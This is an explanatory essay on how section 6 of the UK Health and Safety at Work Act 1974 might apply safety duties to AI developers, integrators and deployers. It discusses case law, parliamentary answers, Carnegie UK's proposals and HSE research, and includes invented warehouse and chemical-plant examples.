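# Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the duties of AI developers and deployers

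## What section 6 requires, and of whom

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act) sets safety duties for those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles that people in Great Britain use at work. These duties are separate from the better-known duties of employers, and they matter when an employer uses a product that it cannot fully test. For example, a shop might hire a cardboard baler, a machine whose hydraulic ram crushes empty boxes into bales. The shop can train its staff and check each morning that the gate shuts, but it cannot recalculate the strength of the frame or repeat the maker's tests on the switch that stops the ram when somebody opens the gate. The shop keeps its duties as an employer, and the 1974 Act places separate duties on the firms that designed, built, imported and hired out the baler.

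Employers who use artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. Many AI products are built on a foundation model, an AI model that one organisation, the developer, trains on broad data and makes available for others to adapt or build into many products. An integrator uses the developer's model to build a product for others, and a deployer puts that product to use. At work, the deployer is usually the employer. The sequence from developer through integrator to deployer is called the value chain. The UK government stated in 2018 that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software, though software may not be an "article" at all. Parliament wrote the section for machinery and chemicals, and its wording is easiest to follow when applied to a machine.

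### From "properly used" to foreseeable use

The 1974 Act grew out of a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, which the government appointed in May 1970 to review the law on safety at work. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens et al., 1972), concluded that outside agencies had a limited ability to raise standards by enforcing rules, and that the country needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". When Maurice Macmillan, the employment secretary, presented the report to the Commons on 19 July 1972, he said the committee wanted a single framework to replace the scattered statutes, a national authority to run it, and protection for almost everyone at work (Hansard, 1972). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, was established in 1975, after the Act (History of OSH, *Reflections on Robens*).

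As first passed, the 1974 Act required designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to ensure that an article was safe "when properly used". Under the original subsection (10), an article was not properly used if the user disregarded relevant information or advice from any of them. If the baler's manual warned staff never to reach past the gate, and a worker did so to free a jammed box, the maker could argue that this was not proper use and so fell outside its duty.

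Parliament removed that reply in the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. The Act's third schedule replaced "when properly used" with all the times when a person at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining the article. A new subsection (10) made the manual one of the things a court must take into account, where before it had been a complete answer. The schedule also added a duty to pass on revised information when a serious risk comes to light, and a stricter rule for importers. A smaller change in the same direction concerned information for customers. The 1974 Act only required firms to see that adequate information would be available in connection with the article's use, but since 1987 each firm has had to take the steps necessary to get it to its own customers.

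### The duties in the present text

These duties apply only if there is an "article for use at work". Section 53, *General interpretation of Part I*, defines this as any plant designed for use or operation by people at work, even if others use it too, and any article designed for use as a component in such plant. Plant "includes any machinery, equipment or appliance". The baler is therefore plant and its gate switch is a component, so the firm that makes the switch owes duties under section 6 in its own right. Supply means sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, either on one's own account or as another's agent. The hire firm is therefore a supplier even though it never sells a baler. The list does not include gifts or licences.

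Section 6(1) places four duties on each designer, manufacturer, importer and supplier. Under paragraph (a), each must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is designed and constructed to be safe whenever a person at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. A baler that is safe in normal use but can drop its ram on a mechanic during a service does not meet that standard. Paragraph (b) requires each of them to carry out, or arrange for someone else to carry out, any testing and examination needed to meet the first duty.

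Paragraph (c) requires that customers receive adequate information about the use for which the article was designed or tested, and about the conditions that keep it safe, including during dismantling and disposal. Paragraph (d) requires that they receive revised information when it becomes known that something poses a serious risk. If gate switches begin to stick in cold warehouses and workers lose fingers, the maker cannot leave the old manual in circulation. The text sets no end date for this duty.

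Both information duties are owed to "persons supplied by that person", so the manufacturer informs the importer, the importer informs the hire firm, and the hire firm informs the shop. Under these two paragraphs, the manufacturer owes nothing to a shop it has never supplied. If the hire firm receives a warning and does not pass it on, the failure is the hire firm's. The duties on design and on revised information apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Paragraph (c), which requires the original information to be adequate, is stricter because it lacks that qualification.

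Subsection (2) binds only those who undertake the design or manufacture of the article. They must carry out, or arrange, any necessary research to discover the risks it may create and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. As worded, the qualification applies to removing risks, not to looking for them. A maker may therefore be able to justify leaving a known hazard in the baler because removing it would cost too much, but would probably find it harder to justify not having done necessary research. Subsection (3) requires whoever erects or installs the article, such as the fitter who bolts the baler to the floor, to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that nothing about the installation makes it unsafe. Subsections (4) and (5) set parallel duties for substances.

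The remaining subsections set how much each firm must do and largely determine how responsibility is divided along a supply chain. Subsection (6) frees a firm from repeating tests, examinations or research that others have carried out, in so far as it is reasonable to rely on the results. The hire firm need not repeat the manufacturer's tests if the results are sound. It could not reasonably rely on those results if, say, it had fitted a different gate, because the manufacturer tested the machine with the original one.

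Subsection (7) limits the duties to things done in the course of a trade, business or other undertaking, whether for profit or not, and to matters within the person's control. A charity that hires out balers is therefore covered. If a hire firm removes the gate from a baler, the manufacturer is not responsible for that change if it could not have prevented it, though it may still be responsible for making the gate too easy to remove.

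Subsection (8) allows a customer to take on part of the manufacturer's responsibility by giving a written undertaking, or promise, to take specified safety steps. Suppose a recycling plant orders the baler without its standard gate because it will stand inside a fenced cell, and promises in writing to build the fence and fit a lock that cuts the power when anyone enters. If the manufacturer supplies the machine on that basis, the promise relieves it of the duty of safe design and construction in paragraph (a) "to such extent as is reasonable having regard to the terms of the undertaking". The promised steps must be specific and sufficient to make the article safe so far as is reasonably practicable. A clause in which the customer agrees to use the machine responsibly would hardly qualify. Subsection (8) applies only to the duty in paragraph (a), so the manufacturer must still provide adequate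 information and pass on later warnings.

Importers get less protection. Under subsection (8A), neither the limit to matters within one's control nor a customer's undertaking relieves an importer of responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did or controlled. If a factory abroad designed the baler badly, the importer can still be responsible for the design. Where a bank buys the baler only to fund the shop's hire-purchase, subsection (9) treats the firm that sold the baler to the bank as the supplier, not the bank.

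Subsection (10) excludes a danger that arises only in circumstances "shown to be" ones that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Any manufacturer can foresee that workers will reach into a baler to clear a jam, but could not reasonably be expected to foresee that a worker would use the ram to jack up a van. In judging whether a firm has met its duty of safe design, a court must also consider any relevant information or advice the firm provided. A clear warning therefore counts in the maker's favour, but it does not settle the case, particularly where a better gate on the baler would have made the warning unnecessary.

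### So far as is reasonably practicable

The phrase "reasonably practicable", which qualifies many of these duties, is older than the 1974 Act. Its standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case brought by a miner's widow and decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every road along which miners travelled. According to a case summary by the advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach, and the court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible".

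Lord Justice Asquith, as quoted in swarb.co.uk's note on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, described the test as a computation in which the owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

An example with invented figures shows how this differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a better gate switch would add £300 to the price of each of 1,000 balers, or £300,000 in all, and would prevent two crushed hands over the machines' working lives. If preventing each injury is worth £100,000, the benefit is £200,000, and on an ordinary comparison the maker could leave the switch out. On Asquith's test it probably could not, because a risk valued at £200,000 is not insignificant beside a sacrifice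 of £300,000. Asquith named no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so borderline cases are open to argument.

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, a defendant charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975 an MP asked for the burden to be moved to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because such defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what means of protection were practicable (Hansard, 1975). In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the defence argued before the Court of Appeal that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence unless the accused had only to raise some evidence on the issue. The court held that the full burden was justified, necessary and proportionate, partly because duty holders have chosen to engage in commercial activity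 and are in charge of it. Records are therefore valuable to a manufacturer. If it weighed the better switch and wrote down why it rejected it, it has evidence to put before the court, and it would have very little if it had never considered the switch.

### The employer's duties alongside

The shop still has its own duties as an employer. Under section 2 of the 1974 Act, an employer must protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees while they are at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing safe plant and systems of work, arranging for articles to be used and handled safely, and giving employees the information, instruction, training and supervision they need. Under section 3, an employer must also conduct its undertaking so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its employment to risks to their health or safety. HSE's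 *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* lists what must be present: an employer or self-employed person with the duty, a risk to someone who is not its employee, and a source for that risk in the way it conducts its business. Section 3 covers a customer who wanders into the shop's loading bay. It might also cover people put at risk by a supplier's business, because every employer owes this duty, whether or not an article is involved.

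The two sets of duties are meant to overlap. Suppose a worker loses a finger because the gate switch stuck in the cold. If the maker never tested the switch at low temperatures, though cold warehouses were an obvious place to use it, the maker has a case to answer under section 6. If the maker discovered the fault and warned the hire firm, which did nothing, the hire firm has a case to answer too. If the warning reached the shop and the manager only pinned it to a noticeboard, the shop faces a charge under section 2. Finding one firm guilty does not clear another. The firms differ in what each could reasonably have done, and a shop with no engineers could do less about a hidden fault than the firm that designed the switch.

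A customer's written undertaking can relieve a supplier of part of its duty under section 6, but sections 2 and 3 have no equivalent provision allowing a supplier's promise to relieve an employer of its duties.

### Enforcement

Section 33(1)(a) makes it a crime to fail to discharge a duty under any of sections 2 to 6. Schedule 3A sets the same penalties for all of these offences, so a supplier faces the same maximum as an employer. In the higher criminal courts, that is two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both. Without prosecuting, inspectors can also serve an improvement notice, which requires a firm to put a breach right, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity likely to involve a risk of serious personal injury. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* gave customs officers the power to detain imported articles for up to two working days to help inspectors.

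The Robens committee saw little use for prosecution as a routine tool. It accepted that inspectors value the threat of prosecution, but considered the process from investigation to fine a slow way to remedy a known danger. It recommended prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused, or could have caused, serious injury. Parliament did not write that restriction into the offence, which requires neither injury nor recklessness. How often suppliers are prosecuted therefore depends largely on the regulator's policy and resources.

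An injured worker cannot sue for a breach of section 6. Section 47 rules out any civil claim for failure to comply with sections 2 to 7, but preserves every right of action that exists apart from the Act. The worker who lost a finger could still claim damages from the shop or the baler's maker, but would have to prove negligence.

### Where section 6 gives way to other law

The 1974 Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own statute, the Health and Safety at Work (Northern Ireland) Order 1978. The law firm DavidsonMorris, in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974*, describes the law there as broadly similar.

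Within Great Britain, the more important boundary is between section 6 and specific product safety law. HSE advises that section 6 applies to articles for use at work where "other more specific product safety law does not apply". Most new machinery comes under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations, which are much more detailed. The manufacturer must meet listed safety requirements, compile a technical file showing how it has met them, mark the machine, supply comprehensive instructions in English and issue a declaration of conformity. On HSE's account, a company that builds a new baler is therefore covered mainly by those regulations, while section 6 applies to the distributor who sells the machine on, the dealer who sells it second-hand and the firm that hires it out. Section 6 also applies to products that no specific regulations cover. An older page by Northern Ireland's regulator,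 HSENI's *UK law on design and supply of products for use at work*, gives hand tools, racking and ladders as examples.

HSE's statement describes which law it will normally apply, but it can still prosecute under section 6 where a more specific law exists. The House of Lords decided this in October 2003. Junttan, a Finnish company, had made a piling rig, a machine that hammers posts into the ground, and supplied it to an English firm with a declaration that it conformed to European requirements. The hammer came down unexpectedly and killed a workman. HSE charged Junttan under section 6, although the machinery regulations of 1992 covered the rig. According to the Law Gazette's report, *Dangerous machinery*, the judges held by three to two that nothing in those regulations prevented the prosecution. Fenwick Elliott's note on the case (2003) put the maximum fine at £20,000 under the 1974 Act,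 the limit at that time in the magistrates' courts, against £5,000 under the regulations. New machinery regulations replaced the old ones in 2008, and the law firm Pinsent Masons, in a guide last updated in 2018, found nothing in them to bar a simultaneous prosecution under the 1974 Act.

HSE's list of workplace product laws includes section 6 and laws on machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, fireworks and protective clothing. Every law on the list except section 6 covers only a particular class of physical product. Section 6 is therefore the only one worded broadly enough that it might apply to an AI product supplied to an employer as software alone.

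## The case for using section 6 to put duties on AI developers

The government said that section 6 covers AI software in its reply to a House of Lords written question, HL8200, which the Labour peer Lord Stevenson of Balmacara tabled on 23 May 2018. He worked on the question with Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that already saw workplace safety law as a model for regulating technology. In 2018 William Perrin, one of its trustees, and Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, proposed a statutory duty of care to reduce harm online. Carnegie UK has said that the proposal drew on the 1974 Act. According to the Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's statutory review of the Online Safety Act*, the proposal became the framework for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

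### The question and the answer

Lord Stevenson asked how far section 6 applied to three uses of AI software at work, and whether testing regimes existed for each. The first use was to control or animate physical things, such as a robot arm. The second was to design articles for use in the workplace, such as a ladder. The third was to support human decisions, made with the employer's computers, that affect people's health and safety, for example by drafting night-shift rotas. The full text of his question is on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

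On 5 June 2018, Baroness Buscombe, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions, said that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". She said the section did not specify a testing regime, so the designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier had to develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". She added that HSE would continue to monitor the technology and respond on the basis of risk.

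The answer did not distinguish between the three uses, although they raise different problems. Software that steers a robot arm is part of a machine, so it comes close to the Act's definition of a component, but a rota program is not part of any machine. When software is used to design a ladder, the person who gets hurt may be standing on the ladder miles from the computer, and section 6 already puts duties on the ladder's designer, whatever tools that designer used. The minister also left out the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which made the duty of safe design sound absolute.

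Letting suppliers choose their own tests gives them freedom but also some risk, because a supplier defending its choice in court could not point to an official list of tests it had passed. It could still argue that section 6 does not cover its software at all, because a minister's answer does not bind a court. A minister speaking 44 years after Parliament passed the Act has no special authority over its meaning.

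The department seems to have made little use of its own answer. A later question cited HL8200 and asked what testing had shown that the AI software supplied to the department was safe, as section 6 required. In its reply, also available on Parallel Parliament, the department said it would work with other public bodies, particularly the AI Safety Institute, and with HSE where appropriate, but it named no test. The department was not admitting a breach, because the duty to test lay with its suppliers, but a customer that took section 6 seriously could have asked them for their results. In December 2025, another minister said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

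### Returning the cost of testing to the supplier

Carnegie UK complained that the 2018 answer had "languished in obscurity". Between December 2022 and September 2023 it brought the answer to the attention of three parliamentary committees and the government. In evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, Carnegie UK (2022) argued on economic grounds that AI needs regulation when a company's use of it imposes costs on workers, customers or other people. It proposed returning those costs to the company that makes the decision, and offered the 1974 Act as a proven way to do so.

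Section 6 extends this reasoning to the supplier. In its response to the government's 2023 white paper on AI, Carnegie UK (2023) pointed out that some products are too complex for the company deploying them to assess fully. It argued that requiring the supplier to test them is efficient because the cost then falls on whoever created the risk. It assumed that insurers would add to the pressure by making such testing part of insurance cover. Writing to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee about large language models, Carnegie UK (2023) listed decisions an AI company might make differently if it bore the full costs of its tools: how thoroughly to test, whether to hold back code, how honest to be about data, and whether to check that data for bias.

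This argument is persuasive about testing, because a developer can test once what hundreds of employers would otherwise each have to test, probably with less skill. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* makes a similar point about AI rules in general, that the government can ask the leading AI companies once instead of asking intermediaries, who lack the expertise, thousands of times.

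Section 6 makes AI companies bear only some of the costs of their tools. A supplier must pay for precautions, but a fine does not compensate anyone, and the supplier bears the cost of an injury only if the worker wins a separate negligence claim. It is also unclear who "the originator of the potential risk" is when one firm trains a model and another connects it to a forklift truck.

### Existing law and the claim that AI is special

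Carnegie UK's second argument is that companies should not escape scrutiny by presenting AI as "somehow novel or special". The 1974 Act focuses on outcomes and on a company's systems and processes, so it does not need rewriting for each technology. HSE published a paper on safety in expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, in 2000. The government's white paper did not mention the Act, but Carnegie UK thought the government should have reasserted it as a baseline and then built its "pro-innovation" policy on top.

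The foundation also objected to waiting for proof of harm. It preferred a version of the precautionary principle, published in 2002 by a group of government risk specialists, that allows an activity to go ahead "at risk" while the evidence is uncertain. Section 6 fits that approach fairly well because it requires research and testing but does not require suppliers to get permission before selling.

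Some safety lawyers share this confidence in existing law. Pinsent Masons has advised that firms can adapt current regulations and guidance to AI "with relative ease". But that advice was for safety professionals in organisations that use AI. Applying an employer's familiar duties to a new tool is a smaller step than treating a model as an article under section 6.

Carnegie UK showed how the existing law might work in practice after a Commons hearing on 15 November 2022, at which Brian Palmer of Amazon answered questions about the use of AI to monitor work in the company's warehouses. In a follow-up submission, Carnegie UK (2022) suggested what MPs could ask companies that use such technology:

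- How far has the warehouse software been tested for safety under section 6, and has any of it failed?
- What risk assessments cover the software that controls warehouse systems, and the monitoring and performance management of staff?
- How does the company assess and reduce the risks of rapid software releases, whether for robots working close to people or for productivity software?

The last question was about Palmer's remark, made twice, on improving processes "on the fly". Any AI supplier would find this question hard, because a test result describes only the version that was tested. A firm that changes its software every week needs to either repeat its tests every week or have a sound way to tell which changes matter.

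Only the first question is directly about section 6. The others mostly concern the employer's own duties. A company that writes software for its own warehouses may have both kinds of duty, because section 6 applies to anyone who designs or manufactures an article in the course of business, even if they never supply it.

Carnegie UK also said that the Act covers software for monitoring workers and managing their performance. The danger here is stress and exhaustion from the pace of work. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, is less confident about the law here. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) describes constant surveillance and faster work as risks that current health and safety frameworks "are not yet fully equipped to address".

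All of this depends on a regulator that can judge the quality of tests. Carnegie UK asked the government to fund HSE to enforce section 6 for AI. For comparison, it noted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had permission to hire 300 people for its work on social media, on top of its staff of about 1,000. It proposed a one-off increase in funding for the larger regulators, which could then charge AI suppliers for work on risk assessment. The TUC also wants more resources for HSE. HSE's account of its role in regulating AI already covers the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products, and HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

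### Responsibility for one's own choices

Carnegie UK told the Lords committee that developers should be responsible for how they develop models, and those who use the models for how they use them. It gave a case about facial recognition as an example. It did not want to move all responsibility from deployers to developers.

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate to compare faces from live cameras with a watchlist. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the police deployed it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near two of the deployments, challenged their legality. One of his grounds was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might have a discriminatory effect. He argued that the police had not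 considered whether the software produced more matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities.

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. A witness for NEC, the manufacturer, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities, but that the precise details were commercially sensitive. An expert, Dr Jain, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias and that the police could not assess it. The court did not settle that disagreement. It said that NEC's wish for confidentiality might be understandable but did not discharge the police's own "non-delegable" duty. It also noted that there was no clear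 evidence that the software was biased.

The case supports the part of Carnegie UK's claim that concerns deployers, since the police could not rely on a manufacturer's assurance when they had no way to check it. The support is only by analogy because, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out, the judgment rests on public sector equality law, which does not apply to private organisations. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as being about how to divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected. Carnegie UK was concerned with the division between the supplier and the user, and the judgment gives little help with that because the claim was against the police, not NEC. Section 6 would add a duty for the supplier to provide adequate information, but only where the risk was to health or safety rather than of discrimination.

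Others have argued for duties on both developers and deployers without relying on section 6. Ritchie compares AI with cars, where some rules govern driving and others require safety features such as seatbelts. Maeve Walsh, who worked on Carnegie UK's campaign for a duty of care and now directs the Online Safety Act Network, wrote in 2026 in support of new legislation on chatbots. Her article, *Tech companies must be criminally liable for harmful chatbots*, argued that developers should have to prove their products safe before release, as makers of toys and kitchen appliances do. That would go further than section 6, which protects people at work and does not require proof of safety before a sale.

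### A warehouse example

The following example is invented, and no court has tested this application of section 6. It assumes that the model and the product built on it both count as articles for use at work, and that providing them to a customer counts as supply.

A British developer supplies a model to an integrator, which uses it in a tool that directs forklift trucks. An employer runs the tool in its warehouse. The model misreads a location once in 10,000 instructions, and the tool issues 5,000 instructions a day, so an error occurs about every two days. Most errors only send a truck to the wrong shelf. If one in 50 sends a truck into an aisle where people are on foot, that happens about once every 100 days.

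**Design.** The developer and the integrator each have a duty to make their own product safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the developer could spend £2 million on further training to cut the error rate to one in 100,000, or one error every 20 days in the warehouse. Suppose the integrator could spend £50,000 on a check that compares each instruction with the stock database and stops the truck if they disagree. If the check caught 99 errors in 100, one would get through about every 200 days, even without the further training. On these figures the integrator would find it very hard to justify leaving out the check. The developer could more easily justify skipping the further training, at least if it has good reason to believe that integrators add such checks. So the firm that trained the model does not necessarily have the heaviest duty.

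**Testing.** The developer has to measure how often the model misreads locations, and the integrator has to test the whole tool, including what a truck does after a misreading. The employer is badly placed to find the fault itself, which illustrates Carnegie UK's point about complexity. If it checked 1,000 instructions, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would have to check about 30,000, which is six days of the tool's output.

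Both firms design products, so both have the duty to carry out research. The developer might find that the model confuses aisle codes that look alike, such as B13 and B18. The integrator might find that errors are most dangerous at shift changes, when more people are on foot.

**Reliance on the developer's tests.** The integrator can rely on the developer's results only where they apply to the warehouse. They are weak evidence of how the model will perform there if the developer measured the error rate on typed instructions and the warehouse uses spoken ones, or if the developer has since replaced the model with a new version. An integrator that knows only that the model "passed" will also struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable. *Bridges* concerned a different duty, but the police had a similar difficulty.

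The developer owes the integrator adequate information about the model. A general warning that outputs may be inaccurate would hardly be adequate if the developer knew the error rate and that similar codes caused most errors. The integrator owes the employer information about the tool, including what the stock check does and when it might fail. The employer must then act on it under section 2, perhaps by renaming the aisles or keeping people out of those where trucks are moving.

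**Revised information.** Six months later the developer updates the model, and the new version misreads one location in 500, or ten a day in this warehouse. Once the developer knows of the fault, it must take steps to inform the integrator, and the integrator must inform the employer. Both duties apply only so far as is reasonably practicable, but sending a message to customers costs very little.

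The fault may take time to discover, because section 6 requires information to be passed down the supply chain but does not require customers to report problems back up it. At the original error rate, one employer would see a truck enter an occupied aisle about three times a year. An integrator with 40 such customers would hear of a case every two or three days if they all reported them, so it would be wise to require such reports in its contracts.

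### Terms of use as a written undertaking

The developer might try to pass its design duty to the integrator under section 6(8) by having the integrator promise in writing to take specified safety steps. Many customers accept a developer's terms of use by clicking a button. Even if a court treated that click as a written promise, the content of the terms would often be a problem.

Terms that only tell customers to evaluate the model's outputs and use it responsibly are as vague as a promise to use a baler responsibly. A ban on using the model to control vehicles is more specific, but it is doubtful whether a promise not to do something counts as taking steps. The ban may matter more to the separate question of whether the use was foreseeable. Offering the same terms to every customer is also a problem, because the steps that would be sufficient in a warehouse differ from those needed in a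 hospital.

A negotiated clause would have a better chance. The integrator could promise to check every location against the stock database, to stop the truck whenever the two don't match, and to test the check before each release. If the developer supplied the model on the basis of that promise, and the steps were sufficient to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, a court could relieve the developer of some or all of its design duty. The promise has to come from the developer's own customer, so an employer's promise to the integrator might relieve the integrator but not the developer.

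Even a good undertaking relieves the developer only of the duty of safe design, so the duty to test remains. The developer could argue, with some force, that the testing duty shrinks too, because it covers only the testing needed to meet the design duty. But that argument does not affect the separate duty under section 6(2) to research the model's risks, or the duties to inform. The integrator still needs to know the error rate to judge whether its promised check is good enough, and the developer must still warn the integrator if it finds that an update has made the model worse.

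## The case for relying on deployers and existing regulators, and the case for a new AI law

Carnegie UK's proposal would give the developer, the integrator and the employer a duty each. HSE and ministers rely more on the organisation that uses the AI and on its existing regulators. In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees instead called for new legal duties on developers.

### Controlling risk at the point of use

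According to HSE, health and safety law rests mainly on the principle that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it. The 1974 Act sets objectives without prescribing methods, so HSE considers that it applies to any technology. Where a use of AI affects health and safety at work, the law requires a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risks, including cyber attack, so far as is reasonably practicable. This work naturally falls to the employer, because the employer decides what to use the AI for.

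The best argument for this approach is that a model's risk depends on where it is used. A language model that summarises documents might leave out something important once in every 200 summaries. If a buying office uses it on suppliers' brochures, an omission means somebody misses a discount. In a chemical plant, each shift might use the same model to summarise its notes for the next. With three handovers a day, the model would leave out something important about every 67 days. If it left out that a fitter had opened a pipe for repair, the next shift could send acid down it.

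The developer's test results would be identical for both customers. Only the plant knows how much its notes matter, and at little cost it can have the two supervisors read the original notes together or keep the model out of handovers. A developer that had to make the model safe for every possible use would have worse options. It could bring the model up to the standard the chemical plant needs, at a cost the buying office has no reason to share, or it could forbid such uses and hope that customers comply.

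A law that applies whatever the technology also doesn't need to define AI. If a forklift truck hits a worker, an inspector can ask much the same questions whether a neural network or ordinary code was steering it. The inspector probably also has a good knowledge of forklifts already. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister whom Ritchie quotes, described the government's policy as regulation at the point of use "by regulators who understand their sectors".

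HSE's principle can apply to developers as well as employers, because a developer that releases a model with a known fault also creates a risk. HSE counts the design and supply of workplace products as part of its remit. But its statement on AI focuses much more on assessing uses than on what suppliers must do, and it does not mention section 6.

### What HSE has found out about AI at work

HSE's own researchers have collected examples of how employers use AI. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, assembled 247 of them from 14 sectors. HSE staff added cases they knew about, and an anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn, supplied 150. The researchers threw out 47 entries that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wish lists. They then used software to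 compare each description with definitions of four areas of use:

- Health and safety management made up 25.9% of the examples. Most of these involved software that drafts risk assessments, procedures and similar documents.
- Control of plant and equipment made up 21.0%. It included quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts and a system that stops the lift on a bin lorry when a worker is in the danger zone.
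- Occupational monitoring made up 16.2%, such as cameras that check for protective equipment and devices that detect tired drivers.
- Maintenance made up only 3.6%, including software that predicts when a machine will fail.

The remaining third, 82 examples, did not match any area closely enough and went into an "Other" category. The researchers checked a sample of 100 and found that the software had chosen correctly 84% of the time.

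These percentages are weak evidence about British industry as a whole. People who answer a LinkedIn survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, and the team had no time to pilot the questions. The study recorded the risks that respondents named, such as over-reliance and workers ignoring too many alerts, but did not measure how often anyone got hurt.

Still, some individual cases are informative. One respondent used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write safety documents, and put its accuracy at over 90%. Managers reviewed its output and did not use it for high-risk operations. HSE's approach worked as intended here, because the employer could not fix a general-purpose model but could limit it to tasks where errors would do little harm and managers would check for them. However, the entry was "N/A" under "assurance", the heading for processes that ensure a system is safe and robust.

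Other employers knew less about what they had bought. In most areas of use, between 6% and 11% of entries gave the type of AI as "Don't know", and for computer vision the figure was 23.5%. Chambers and colleagues suggested that many purchasers do not clearly understand the technology in the products they buy. An employer can manage a camera system sensibly without knowing that it contains a neural network, but would find it much harder to guess that the system misses people in low light unless the supplier had tested for that and told the employer.

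HSE may yet say more to suppliers. The statement it published at the end of 2025 contained no plan for guidance on AI. In a later version, HSE promises guidance in 2026/27 but does not say whether it will cover suppliers or only employers. HSE is also working with the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national product regulator, on a review of product safety that includes AI, which could matter more to suppliers than the guidance. In addition, HSE plans to consult on changes to the regulations for reporting workplace injuries and dangerous incidents. If the new reports recorded whether AI was involved, HSE could spot a fault that appears once in each of 50 workplaces, which no single employer could do. In its outline of the consultation, HSE mentions a digital reporting service but not AI.

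### The minister's account of upstream risk

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the government's general approach before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him how the UK manages risk "upstream", during design and development. According to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that existing law treats AI no differently from older statistical methods, and that developers are subject to it. He listed data protection, the Human Rights Act, the public sector equality duty and equality law. He did not list the 1974 Act, which is not very surprising before a human rights committee. But if the government's 2018 answer is right, section 6 is one of the few British laws that put duties directly on the designers of AI.

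Narayan said that most regulators check compliance after release. Before release, the main check comes from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system from deployment, Narayan's one clear example was the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He did say that ministers wanted developers to face a distinct criminal liability for one harm, the ability of a model to create child sexual abuse material.

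Testing by agreement lets the institute see models early, including models from foreign companies that a British regulator might struggle to compel. Narayan saw no reason to think that reforming the institute would improve its access. But the institute cannot order a company to fix what it finds. Ritchie compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers. He also expects companies to become warier of sharing their models as the dangers grow, because a warning from the institute could help somebody sue them for negligence.

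Relying on existing law also requires somebody to know what that law does not cover. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of regulatory gaps that a Commons committee requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen any single review of the gaps on AI. His department had found one gap, which left some AI chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, and had sought powers to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same. Those regulators include HSE, which answers to the Department for Work and Pensions.

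### The case for a new statute

The committee was not persuaded. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It concluded that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems, who often have less power and money and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It said the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems", and that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

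The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in its 2023 work on AI supply chains that duties should fall on those able to act. Under this principle, the developer and the chemical plant would share responsibility. The developer can measure how often its model leaves something out and try to reduce these omissions, and the plant can decide whether a supervisor should trust a summary. The principle conflicts with the government's approach mainly over faults that a user can neither see nor correct, and over contracts. A clause that makes the customer pay for any harm does not prevent the harm, and it gives the developer less reason to spend money on prevention.

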